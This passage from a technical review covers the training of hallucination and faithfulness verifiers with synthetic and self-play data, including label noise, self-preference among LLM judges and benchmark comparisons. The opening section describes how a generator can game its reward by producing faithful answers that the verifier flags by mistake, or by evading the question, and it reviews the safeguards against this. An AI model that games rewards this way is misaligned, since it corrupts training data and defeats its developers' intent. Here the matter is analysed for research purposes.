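*Absolute Zero* can find the right answer to a puzzle by running a program. Nothing similar exists for faithfulness, so the generator can earn rewards without writing a hallucination. It might write a faithful answer that the verifier flags by mistake in one reading out of ten. This earns a reward of 0.9, and if the answer enters the training data as "hallucinated", it trains the verifier to repeat its mistake. The generator can also avoid the question. In one example from the researchers' prompts, the question asks when an English chemist died, and the answer gives his name and says he was active in the mid-19th century.

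Yang and colleagues use three safeguards. An answer earns a reward only if it passes two checks. First, it must not contain HotpotQA's correct answer, including abbreviations or aliases of it, as judged by a model. Second, it must introduce a new entity, such as a name or date. The third safeguard is a penalty for trivial answers, including those that a model given another prompt classifies as evasive.

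Each safeguard would reject some real hallucinations. Here are three about the Harlow Street library:

| Safeguard | Question | Hallucinated answer | Why it is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer must be missing | When did the library reopen? | "On 3 March, with a new café." | It contains "3 March" |
| New entity must appear | Did the library reopen before or after the work? | "It reopened before the work." | It names nothing new |
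| Trivial answers lose reward | When did the library reopen? | "As soon as the flood damage had been repaired." | It gives no date, although the flood is invented |

The first case is the most worrying because baseless additions like the café are common in RAGTruth. The generator can't get any reward for them here. If the base model wrote the sentence about the café when its output was meant to be faithful, the filter could accept it as a faithful example because the date is right.

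The checks can also accept a faithful answer as a hallucination. Suppose the question is what share of the bill the charity paid, and the stored answer is "a third". The answer "It paid £700,000" is correct, but it doesn't contain the stored answer and it introduces a new figure. It could therefore enter the training data as a hallucination and teach the verifier to reject claims that need a calculation, such as the one about £1.4 million.

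To test the safeguards, Yang and colleagues compared versions of the generator on 500 questions and inspected ten answers from each. These tests used a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Version | Hallucinated, out of ten | Answers kept, out of 500 | Average reward of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| No gating checks | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |
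| No safeguards | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

Ten answers are enough to show that the gating checks matter, since 0 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 are very unlikely to come from the same underlying rate. But the sample is too small to show that the penalty improves the labels, because with 9 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The rewards of 1.000 don't fit the published formula. With ten readings, the highest possible reward is 0.9, and a faithful answer that the verifier never flags should earn 0. The versions without gating checks probably gave full reward to answers the verifier never flagged. If so, the published formula might have prevented some of this cheating even without the checks.

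With all the safeguards in place, the average reward was 0.288, which means that the verifier caught the kept errors about 71% of the time. These errors were much easier to catch than the ones the reward favours. The method is also wasteful, because only 18% of the answers were usable. If half of the 10,000 examples in a training stage are hallucinated, the generator has to write about 27,000 answers to supply those 5,000.

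Labels may also get worse from round to round, which a single inspection can't show. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in two other self-play systems, estimated label accuracy fell as the models writing the questions got stronger, from 72% to 61% in one and from 79% to 63% in the other.

A generator can also meet the target legitimately but with very little variety. The software paper describes a "tunnel-vision" strategy, in which a model that writes multiplication problems makes them hard enough just by adding digits. A hallucination generator could do the same by changing one digit of a date in every answer. Yang and colleagues don't report which kinds of error their generator wrote. Basing each answer on a different question and set of passages should help, and the software paper recommends that kind of variety.

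### What the rounds achieved

On RAGTruth, the verifier's average F1 rose from 72.9 after the first round to 74.3 after the third. For comparison, the first row below is the same base model trained on RAGTruth's labels by reinforcement learning, without self-play:

| Version | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
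| Round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o scored 74.5 when it reasoned first. But the same 7B model scored 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on RAGTruth's labels, with no reasoning and no self-play. One round of self-play raised the fine-tuned model's score to 80.5.

Most of the improvement is on business descriptions, even though the self-play data contains only questions and answers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that transfers between tasks, but part of the gain may simply come from the verifier flagging more descriptions as hallucinated. Recall on business descriptions rose from 61.1% to 77.2%, while precision fell slightly. Flagging more helps F1 here because about two thirds of the descriptions are hallucinated, so flagging every description would already score 80. Balanced accuracy,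 calculated using that rate, rose by about four points, compared with nine for F1.

The later rounds added only 1.4 points to the average, and chance could explain much of that. The stronger evidence for training the generator comes from an experiment on the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In one version the generator kept training, and in the other it stayed as it was. The scores are average macro-F1:

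| | Generator trained each round | Fixed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

The first round showed no clear difference. In the second, the verifier with the fixed generator lost almost ten points. On council meeting summaries, its score fell from 84.4 to 62.6.

Easy examples alone can't explain a drop that large, since they should leave the verifier as it was. Wrong labels may make up a growing share of the examples that can still change it. Suppose the fixed generator writes 1,000 answers that are all labelled unfaithful, but 100 of them are actually faithful. At first, the verifier is inconsistent on 300 of the real errors and 30 of the faithful answers, so 9% of the examples that can change it have wrong labels. Later, it is inconsistent on only 60 of the real errors but still on the 30 faithful answers, so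 the share with wrong labels rises to a third. The verifier may also have learned to recognise the generator's style, or a single training run may have gone badly.

New examples also helped in the software experiments, where a model trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept creating its own. However, aiming new examples at a verifier's weaknesses can narrow what it learns. Yuan and colleagues measured which types of error their 7B verifier missed, generated more of those, and retrained it. After four rounds, its macro-F1 was 14.9 points higher on HaluEval, 12.4 points lower on TruthfulQA (a test about common misconceptions), and almost unchanged on ClearFacts. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from the dataset's length cue rather than better checking.

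### How much supervision is left

Yang and colleagues say that their verifier improves "without external supervision". It doesn't learn from a stronger model's labels or reasoning, which is a real difference from FaithLens. But people supplied information at several points:

- RAGTruth's human labels decide which reasoning the first verifier learns from.
- HotpotQA's answers help to decide which generated answers count as faithful and which as hallucinated.
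- A ready-made language tool finds the entities for the second gating check.

To save time in the LLM-AggreFact experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on reasoning they had collected from another model, Qwen2.5-7B. RAGTruth's labels also helped train the verifier, and RAGTruth is one of the eleven datasets in the benchmark used to test it.

The method therefore gets more from existing human labels. A developer without such labels would need another starting point, and one working with contracts or medical notes would also need questions with known answers in that field.

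### Evaluators that teach themselves

*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani et al., 2026) uses no human faithfulness labels in its main method. It also starts with one model as both the example writer and the verifier, but it updates only the verifier.

The writer first summarises instructional articles from wikiHow, and each sentence of these summaries becomes a faithful example. The writer then rewrites each article so that it gives contradictory instructions, and summarises the false version. Sentences from the second summary, paired with the original article, become the hallucinated examples. For the library, the writer might produce a report in which the work took two years, summarise that report accurately, and pair the summary with the real report.

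Next, the verifier explains and judges each sentence. If its verdict matches the label, the explanation and verdict become a training example. If not, it gets up to two more tries, and the researchers drop the sentence if those also fail. They fine-tune the verifier on the resulting examples, draw another thousand articles, and repeat the process up to five times.

Rewriting the article avoids some of the problems of inserting errors directly. The writer's last step is to summarise either the original or the rewritten article faithfully, so the faithful and unfaithful sentences should have a similar style. Rewriting is also easier for a 7B model. Verifiers gained an average of 10.6 points of balanced accuracy with rewritten articles, compared with 7.2 when the same writer inserted errors into sentences. Using a 72B model to insert the errors raised the gain from that method to 9.6 points.

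A sentence such as "The library reopened after building work" is true of both reports but would be labeled "hallucinated". The only safeguard is to discard any sentence that the verifier accepts three times. This removes true sentences that were mislabeled, but it also removes real errors that the verifier misses each time, so the hardest examples never reach the training data.

Alfano and colleagues tested the verifiers on human-labeled answers and summaries in seven languages. These are averages of balanced accuracy:

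| Model | Before | Best reported version | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 76.1 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.0 | not applicable | not applicable |

The weaker model gained a lot, but its three-run average was still slightly below that of MiniCheck-7B, a model trained only on English. Gemma improved by about two points.

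With a fixed generator, the verifiers stopped improving but did not collapse as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The average gain across five models was 6.2 points after one iteration, 9.7 after three and 9.3 after five. The difference may be partly because these verifiers learned by copying explanations that had led to the expected verdict, while Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A fixed generator evidently limits progress in both cases.

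Human labels didn't help in the one comparison Alfano and colleagues made. They replaced half of the synthetic examples with human-labeled news summaries, machine-translated into most of the other languages. The gain fell from 10.0 to 8.0 points, even though two of the eight test sets came from the same human-labeled collection. But the change also replaced instructional articles with translated news, so the human labels may not have caused the drop.

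They also varied the language of the training articles while testing on all seven languages. The paper gives an average gain of 7.8 points for English, the highest of any option, but its individual results for the five models average 9.3. The table uses those individual results:

| Training language | Average gain, five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| French | 8.1 | 10.1 |
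| All seven languages | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Five European languages | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Spanish | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| German | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Hindi | 5.7 | 8.2 |

English is a sensible default for training data, and it can help with very different languages. Training on English articles alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's Hindi score from 57.5 to 75.9 over three runs. But much of English's lead comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which lost ten points when trained on German. Without that model, English and German score almost the same.

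Alfano and colleagues recommend training only in languages the starting model knows well. Including a test language in the training data correlated with better results when the model scored above 65% on a general-knowledge test in that language, and with worse results when it scored lower. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2 in each direction, and there are clear exceptions. Gemma-2-2B scored 47% on the knowledge test in German, yet it gained 15.4 points from German articles and 12.8 from English ones.

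## How the labelling model's errors and preferences are passed on

Nearly every method described so far relies on an LLM's judgment to label a claim, confirm that deleting a sentence removed the evidence, or filter rationales. Some of these judgments are wrong, and the damage depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Take 1,000 claims, each of which its document supports. In 800 of them, the claim repeats a figure from the document. The other 200 need a calculation, like the one about the council's £1.4 million. Two teacher models each mislabel 150 of the 1,000 claims. Teacher A's mistakes are random, so it mislabels 15% of each kind. Teacher B gets every repeated figure right but rejects 150 of the 200 calculations. Suppose that a student model learns the more common label for each kind of claim:

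| | Repeated figures mislabeled | Calculations mislabeled | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 120 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 0% |
| Teacher B | 0 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 15% | 20% |

Teacher A's student doesn't pick up its teacher's mistakes, because 85% of the labels for each kind are right. Teacher B's student learns to treat calculations as unsupported, so it rejects even the 50 that its teacher accepted and performs worse than the teacher.

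The example shows why a teacher's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the student's, although real claims don't fall into two tidy groups and random mistakes still slow learning down. People who checked 100 random labels from each teacher would find about 15 errors in either set. They could tell the teachers apart only by also recording the kind of claim behind each error, which would show that Teacher B had mislabelled about 15 of some 20 calculations. A small human audit can therefore expose a large systematic error if it includes enough claims of the affected kind. The label check in *MiniCheck*, with 40 examples per dataset, was too small for such a breakdown.

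### Training on noisy labels

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a real detector. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ with its human-checked labels and with four noisier sets, then tested every version on human labels:

| Training labels | Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | | | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | An LLM labeled every answer | 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |
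| Dissenting workers | All minority votes by randomly chosen annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels | Randomly chosen minority votes | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | Chance | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |

Mistakes by the judge and the dissenting annotators depend on the example, while random label flips do not. The paper's introduction says that example-dependent noise significantly hinders detection, "as opposed to random" noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two.

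The table doesn't show clearly which kind of noise does the most harm. Random flips lowered F1 the most but didn't lower accuracy, while the other three kinds lowered accuracy by between 2.6 and 4.3 points. Much of this could be due to chance. Even a test on all 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+ would leave each F1 uncertain by about 0.02, and the actual test used only some of them.

The experiment may also understate the harm from the judge's labels. The judge was too strict. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 47% of answers, although only 35% were hallucinated. A detector trained on its labels would probably also flag too many answers, but Chen and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which can undo excess strictness. A developer without human labels couldn't make that correction.

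Evidence from ordinary text classification is clearer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to random label errors but quite vulnerable to errors made by automatic labellers. Methods designed to handle noisy labels didn't always help in that study and sometimes made results worse.

Estimating the noise is more dependable when the aim is to count hallucinations. Suppose an audit shows that a judge catches a share s of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share f of faithful ones. If p is the true hallucination rate, the judge will flag a share q of all answers:

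q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the TRIVIA+ judge, s is 0.821, f is about 0.289 and q is about 0.474. The formula recovers the true rate of 35% from the judge's 47%, but it can't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't be used to correct a training set.

Detectors that learned from only a few labels were less affected by label noise. Chen and colleagues also gave an LLM judge three labeled examples in its prompt. The judge's F1 was 0.692 when the labels were correct and between 0.685 and 0.692 when they were noisy.

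### Testing against an LLM's labels

When the wrong labels are in the test set, they distort the scores. Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors against human labels and then against the LLM judge's labels. SelfCheckGPT, in the third row, compares an answer with other answers that a model generates to the same question:

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
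|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| The judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The four detectors score almost the same on human labels, but the two that are versions of the judge seem close to perfect on the judge's labels. F1 rises for every detector partly because the judge labels more answers as hallucinated, but that can't explain the 19-point jump in accuracy for the two versions of the judge. The figures imply that the judge with three examples repeated about 88% of the original judge's wrong verdicts, compared with about 26% if the two judges' mistakes had been unrelated.

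The same thing can happen when one teacher labels both the training data and the test data. Suppose the teacher mislabels 250 of 1,000 test claims. Its student repeats 200 of those mistakes and adds 50 of its own. An unrelated verifier is right about 80% of claims, whether or not the teacher was:

| | Student | Unrelated verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a correct label | 700 | 600 |
| Agrees with a wrong label | 200 | 50 |
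| Score against the teacher's labels | 90% | 65% |
| Correctly rejects a wrong label | 50 | 200 |
| True accuracy | 75% | 80% |

The student is the worse verifier but scores 25 points higher, because every mistake it learned from the teacher is marked correct. Adding more test claims labelled by the same teacher would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Chen and colleagues varied the training labels and the test labels separately, so their results don't show how large this effect is when one judge produces both sets of labels.

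A weak version of this loop exists in ClearFacts, the cleaned benchmark. Seo and colleagues used four LLMs to help find wrong human labels, and one of them, Llama-3.1-405B, also generated the synthetic training data for ClearCheck and MiniCheck 7B. The benefit to those verifiers is probably small, because people confirmed every correction.

Test labels and a detector can also share a bias without having a model in common. Many evaluations label answers by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that several established detectors lost up to 45.9% of their performance when the test used labels closer to human judgment. Simple rules based on response length could rival complex detectors. Word overlap depends partly on length, so ROUGE labels probably inflated the scores of detectors that respond to length.

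### Whether models favour their own outputs

A teacher might also judge its own text more leniently. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person and chose the better one. If two models were neutral, the rates at which they chose their own summaries over each other's would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

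GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at recognising their own text, their preference for that text grew in proportion. But swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

Much of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary confusion. A model that can't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then choose its own worse answer fairly often by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model, and measured the difference:

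self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

Four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, were repeated with this control. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 points of that was specific to its own text. More of the effect remained for some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, where 22.9 points of the original 43.5% was specific to its own text.

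Other recent work still finds that LLM judges favour their own outputs or those of their model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLMs ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiar wording explained self-preference by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, some self-preference remained on programming tasks but almost none on medical ones.

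All four of these studies asked about general quality or correctness, so their figures don't transfer to faithfulness labels. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, come closer. They had nine LLMs answer 596 prompts and rate one another's responses on six qualities, one of which was faithfulness to the input. Three people rated every response as well. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

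LLM's rating = judge's usual strictness + β × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the response) + λ (if a model from the same family wrote it)

γ measures how much more generously a model rates its own response than another response that people rated equally highly. Across all six qualities, γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and λ was positive for the GPT and Claude families. On faithfulness alone, however, most models showed little or no self-bias. The exceptions were Mistral Large, which favoured its own responses more on this quality than on the others, and Llama 3 8B, which rated its own much more harshly. Controlling for response length barely changed the estimates.

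*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three LLM judges to check whether long responses were grounded in a given document. The judges rated their own models' outputs 3.23% higher on average. This suggests that self-preference in faithfulness labels exists but is small, and that it varies from model to model.

The bigger risk may be that the generator and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that this is often the case when both models come from the same family. If a model misreads a drug abbreviation when it summarises a patient's notes, a judge from the same family may misread it the same way and label the summary faithful. The review also reports that LLM judges are poor at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries.

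TrueTeacher and PsiloQA largely avoided this problem because their teachers labeled the outputs of much smaller models. It may be harder to avoid when a developer wants examples of current models' mistakes, since the best available teacher may belong to the same family as the model being tested. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend splitting any human-checked sample by whether the judge and the model that wrote the output belong to the same family. Comparing the two groups can show whether the teacher misses more errors in outputs from its own family.

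### Preference leakage

A judge's preference for its own text can also extend to another model trained on that text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score is based on how far each student's win rate with its related judge is above its average win rate across that judge and the rival's judge. If a student wins 60% of the time with its related judge and 40% with the other, its average is 50%, so the related judge's rate is 20% above the average. The score is the mean of this figure for the two students in a pair.

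With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. For the first pair, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the data:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
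| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up features of their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

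These were again judgments of general quality, and a verifier that outputs only a label has no style for a judge to favour. Two further results suggest that the effect is weaker for labels. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. It also fell to 5.2% when the large model only chose the better of two existing responses, instead of writing the text that the student copied. Rationales are more exposed to leakage, because a student copies its teacher's wording and another LLM often scores the result. FaithLens was trained on output from DeepSeek and its explanations were scored by OpenAI models, which sensibly keeps the teacher and the judge separate.

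Li and colleagues tested several corrections on human-labeled comparisons involving GPT-4 and models trained on its outputs. Without correction, their measure of biased errors was 17.8. Warning the judge in its prompt didn't reduce it (18.3), and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores worked best, lowering it to 7.3, but required a separate held-out set of data.

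### Using several teachers

Labels from different model families should have fewer mistakes in common. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistake on 15% of claims and each errs separately on another 5%, the vote is right only 84% of the time. The student would then learn the shared mistakes, with even fewer examples to contradict them.

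In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested voting among twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People had compared the responses on five criteria, including truthfulness. A majority vote of the five best judges averaged a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at 49.4. A vote of all twelve scored 45.7 because the weaker judges pulled it down. On truthfulness alone, the five-judge vote led by 0.4 points.

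The result concerns truthfulness rather than faithfulness to a document, but it fits the earlier maths experiment by Min and colleagues, in which weights learned from trusted labels worked much better than a plain average. Without trusted labels, a developer can estimate each teacher's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. This usually assumes that the teachers make mistakes independently, because three teachers that made the same mistakes would all look reliable.

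### Strict and lenient teachers

Changing a teacher's prompt can change its standard dramatically. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each judge, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) later compared two prompts with newer models. The GPT-5 rows are calculated from its reported precision and recall on 320 responses:

| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
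|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one verdict on the whole response | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, structured output | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, structured output with a second check | 18% | 39% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, slightly modified prompt | 32% | 27% |

GPT-5's labels were more accurate overall with the original prompt (79%, compared with 72%), because about four fifths of the responses were grounded. But those labels could ruin a student. Let h be the true probability that a response is ungrounded, and suppose that GPT-5's mistakes are random within each class. The probability that its label reads "ungrounded" is then:

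0.28 × h + 0.07 × (1 − h)

This probability is never above 0.28, so a student model that learned these probabilities perfectly and used the default threshold of 0.5 would accept every response, however bad. With the modified prompt, the probability passes 0.5 when h is 0.56, which is close to where it should pass.

This kind of systematic error is unusually easy to fix. The student still gives riskier responses higher scores, so lowering its threshold to about 0.175 would restore the right verdicts, and a small human-labeled sample is enough to find roughly that value. In practice, though, GPT-5 probably misses subtle errors more often than obvious ones, and changing the threshold can't correct for a kind of error that the student never learned to detect.

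### Outside knowledge, length and language

LLM judges sometimes follow their own knowledge instead of the text they are given, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers showed. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, argue that most tests miss this because they examine either faithfulness to a source or truth about the world, but not both.

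In Seo and colleagues' example from a football report, a model accepted a statement because it treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same club, although an annotator who didn't know the nickname might have rejected it. A small student model may not have learned the nickname. From such labels, it could learn to accept names that are missing from the document, including wrong ones. An audit for this problem needs claims that are true but unsupported and claims that are false but supported by the document. A random sample may contain few of either.

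The evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer responses is mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that LLMs rated longer responses higher, but so did people, and the link between length and LLM ratings effectively disappeared after they accounted for the human ratings. Leniency towards long answers would be especially harmful in a labelling model, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

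Document length seems to matter less for LLM judges than their raw F1 scores suggest. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000. But fewer of the answers based on long documents were hallucinated (28%, compared with 40%). If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, that difference alone would have lowered its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B fell much further, from 0.725 to 0.504, perhaps because Chen and colleagues had to drop the longest 16% of its training examples.

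In languages other than English, a judge's errors are hard to distinguish from differences between annotators. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges' performance varied by language, but their human annotators rated the two responses equally truthful in 98.8% of the Spanish pairs and only 28.0% of the Yoruba pairs. That gap could partly reflect the responses themselves and partly how annotators applied the instructions. Neither this study nor PsiloQA, whose labels were checked only in English, shows how much worse an LLM's faithfulness labels are in other languages.

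### Leaving out doubtful cases

A teacher can also leave a claim unlabelled. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that adding an "unknown" option improved the already high accuracy of an LLM that compares short answers with known correct ones. It is less clear whether this would help with faithfulness training, since TrueTeacher's student got slightly worse when Gekhman and colleagues removed its teacher's low-confidence labels.

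Seo and colleagues' review suggests what a more selective filter would remove. Discarding every example flagged by all three of their LLM checks, without human review, would have removed a fifth of the dataset, but only 68 of the 344 discarded examples would have been good. Their filter checks existing human labels. For data like MiniCheck's, it could instead check the label that follows from how each example was made, though nobody seems to have tested whether training on the remaining examples would produce a better verifier.

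## How verifiers trained on synthetic data compare with the alternatives

In December 2025, Si and colleagues tested five trained verifiers, including their own FaithLens, and nine general LLMs on twelve tasks: the eleven cleaned LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer. One of the five, AlignScore, dates from 2023 and learned from existing datasets for seven language tasks, so it shows what a verifier can do without the newer synthetic data. The scores are average macro-F1:

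| System | Training examples | Source of the labels | Parameters | Twelve tasks | Without HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | Existing datasets | 355 million | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| FactCG | 52,000 | ANLI and GPT-4-family models | 435 million | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| ClearCheck | 82,000 | ANLI and Llama 3.1 405B | 8 billion | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 35,000 | ANLI and Llama 3.1 405B | 7 billion | 80.7 | 81.2 |
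| Hallucination Self-Play | – | RAGTruth's human labels, then self-play | 4 billion | – | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | none for this task | – | 671 billion | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | none for this task | – | undisclosed | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| FaithLens | 28,000 | FactCG's data, filtered with DeepSeek | 8 billion | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The last column, calculated from the individual results, leaves out HoVer because Yang and colleagues did not include it when they tested Hallucination Self-Play in July 2026. They compare Hallucination Self-Play's eleven-task average of 84.4 with FaithLens's twelve-task average of 86.4, a gap of 2.0 points. On the same eleven tasks, FaithLens is ahead by 2.4 points.

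### How much the ranking means

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve tasks, FaithLens on four, and they were equal on HoVer. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because it did much better on one-sentence news summaries (79.0 vs. 72.7) and council meeting summaries (87.2 vs. 79.8).

FactCG's lead over AlignScore is also fragile, because it comes entirely from AggreFact-CNN, where AlignScore scored 45.7 and FactCG 76.9. The cleaned version of that dataset has only 83 claims, 21 of them unsupported. Without it, both verifiers average 78.3. Training on FactCG's synthetic data therefore worked about as well as training on AlignScore's collection, which is 90 times larger.

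Making the verifier bigger didn't help much by itself. Without rationales, filtering or reinforcement learning, FaithLens scored 79.1, less than a point above FactCG, which is 18 times smaller.

The LLMs' scores depend heavily on the prompt. OpenAI's o1 scored 76.8 without examples in Si and colleagues' comparison. With nine worked examples, in Seo and colleagues' June 2025 tests, it scored 85.4 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and 85.3 on HoVer. Llama 3.1 405B also scored about eight points higher with the examples. The two papers' scores for ClearCheck and MiniCheck 7B differ by only about a point, so the prompt probably explains most of the difference for the LLMs. GPT-5.2 might gain less because it already scores well without examples, but Si and colleagues didn't test this. Mistakes in the test labels can also lower LLMs' scores. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026),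 LLMs' accuracy rose after people reviewed disputed labels.

OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2, but nobody seems to have published their scores on these twelve tasks. *Just Ask Jev* (September 2026) reports related results for Jev, a "decision model" that takes a text and a question about it and returns a score. Jev had no special training for checking faithfulness. Its ROC-AUC was 0.755 on the harder of two LLM-AggreFact samples. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one about faithfulness. These figures can't be compared with the macro-F1 scores above.

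### Human labels from the same domain

RAGTruth's training set makes it possible to compare human and synthetic data on one test. Yang and colleagues report these F1 scores for detecting hallucinated responses:

| Verifier | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning first | 59.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 72.8 |
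| Qwen2.5-7B, human labels | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| The same, plus one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-bootstrapped with reasoning | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

A small model fine-tuned on human labels beat GPT-4o by 4.4 points on average, but it was 13 points better on question answering and almost five points worse on news summaries. On question answering, GPT-4o caught slightly more hallucinations (80.0%, compared with 74.4%), but only 51.0% of its flags were correct, compared with 76.3% for the fine-tuned model.

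The fine-tuned model had probably learned what RAGTruth's annotators count as a hallucination. Some of their rules are hard to guess, such as the one about empty fields in business records. It may also have learned to overlook the kinds of error the annotators missed, which would raise its score on a test labeled by the same people.

Self-play still helped after the human labels, for Llama-3.1-8B (from 77.3 to 78.4) as well as for Qwen2.5-7B.

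The self-bootstrapped verifier also relied on RAGTruth's human labels, so its lower score doesn't show how well synthetic data works without them. With those labels but without self-play, the reasoning version scored only 70.1, so the training method seems to account for much of the gap between 74.3 and 78.9.

Yang and colleagues' results on LLM-AggreFact suggest how far the benefit of RAGTruth's labels extends. The macro-F1 scores below separate the benchmark's relabeled RAGTruth sample from its other ten datasets:

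| Verifier | RAGTruth | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on reasoning selected with RAGTruth's labels | 93.5 | 81.4 |
| The same, after two rounds of self-play | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| FaithLens | 86.8 | 86.8 |
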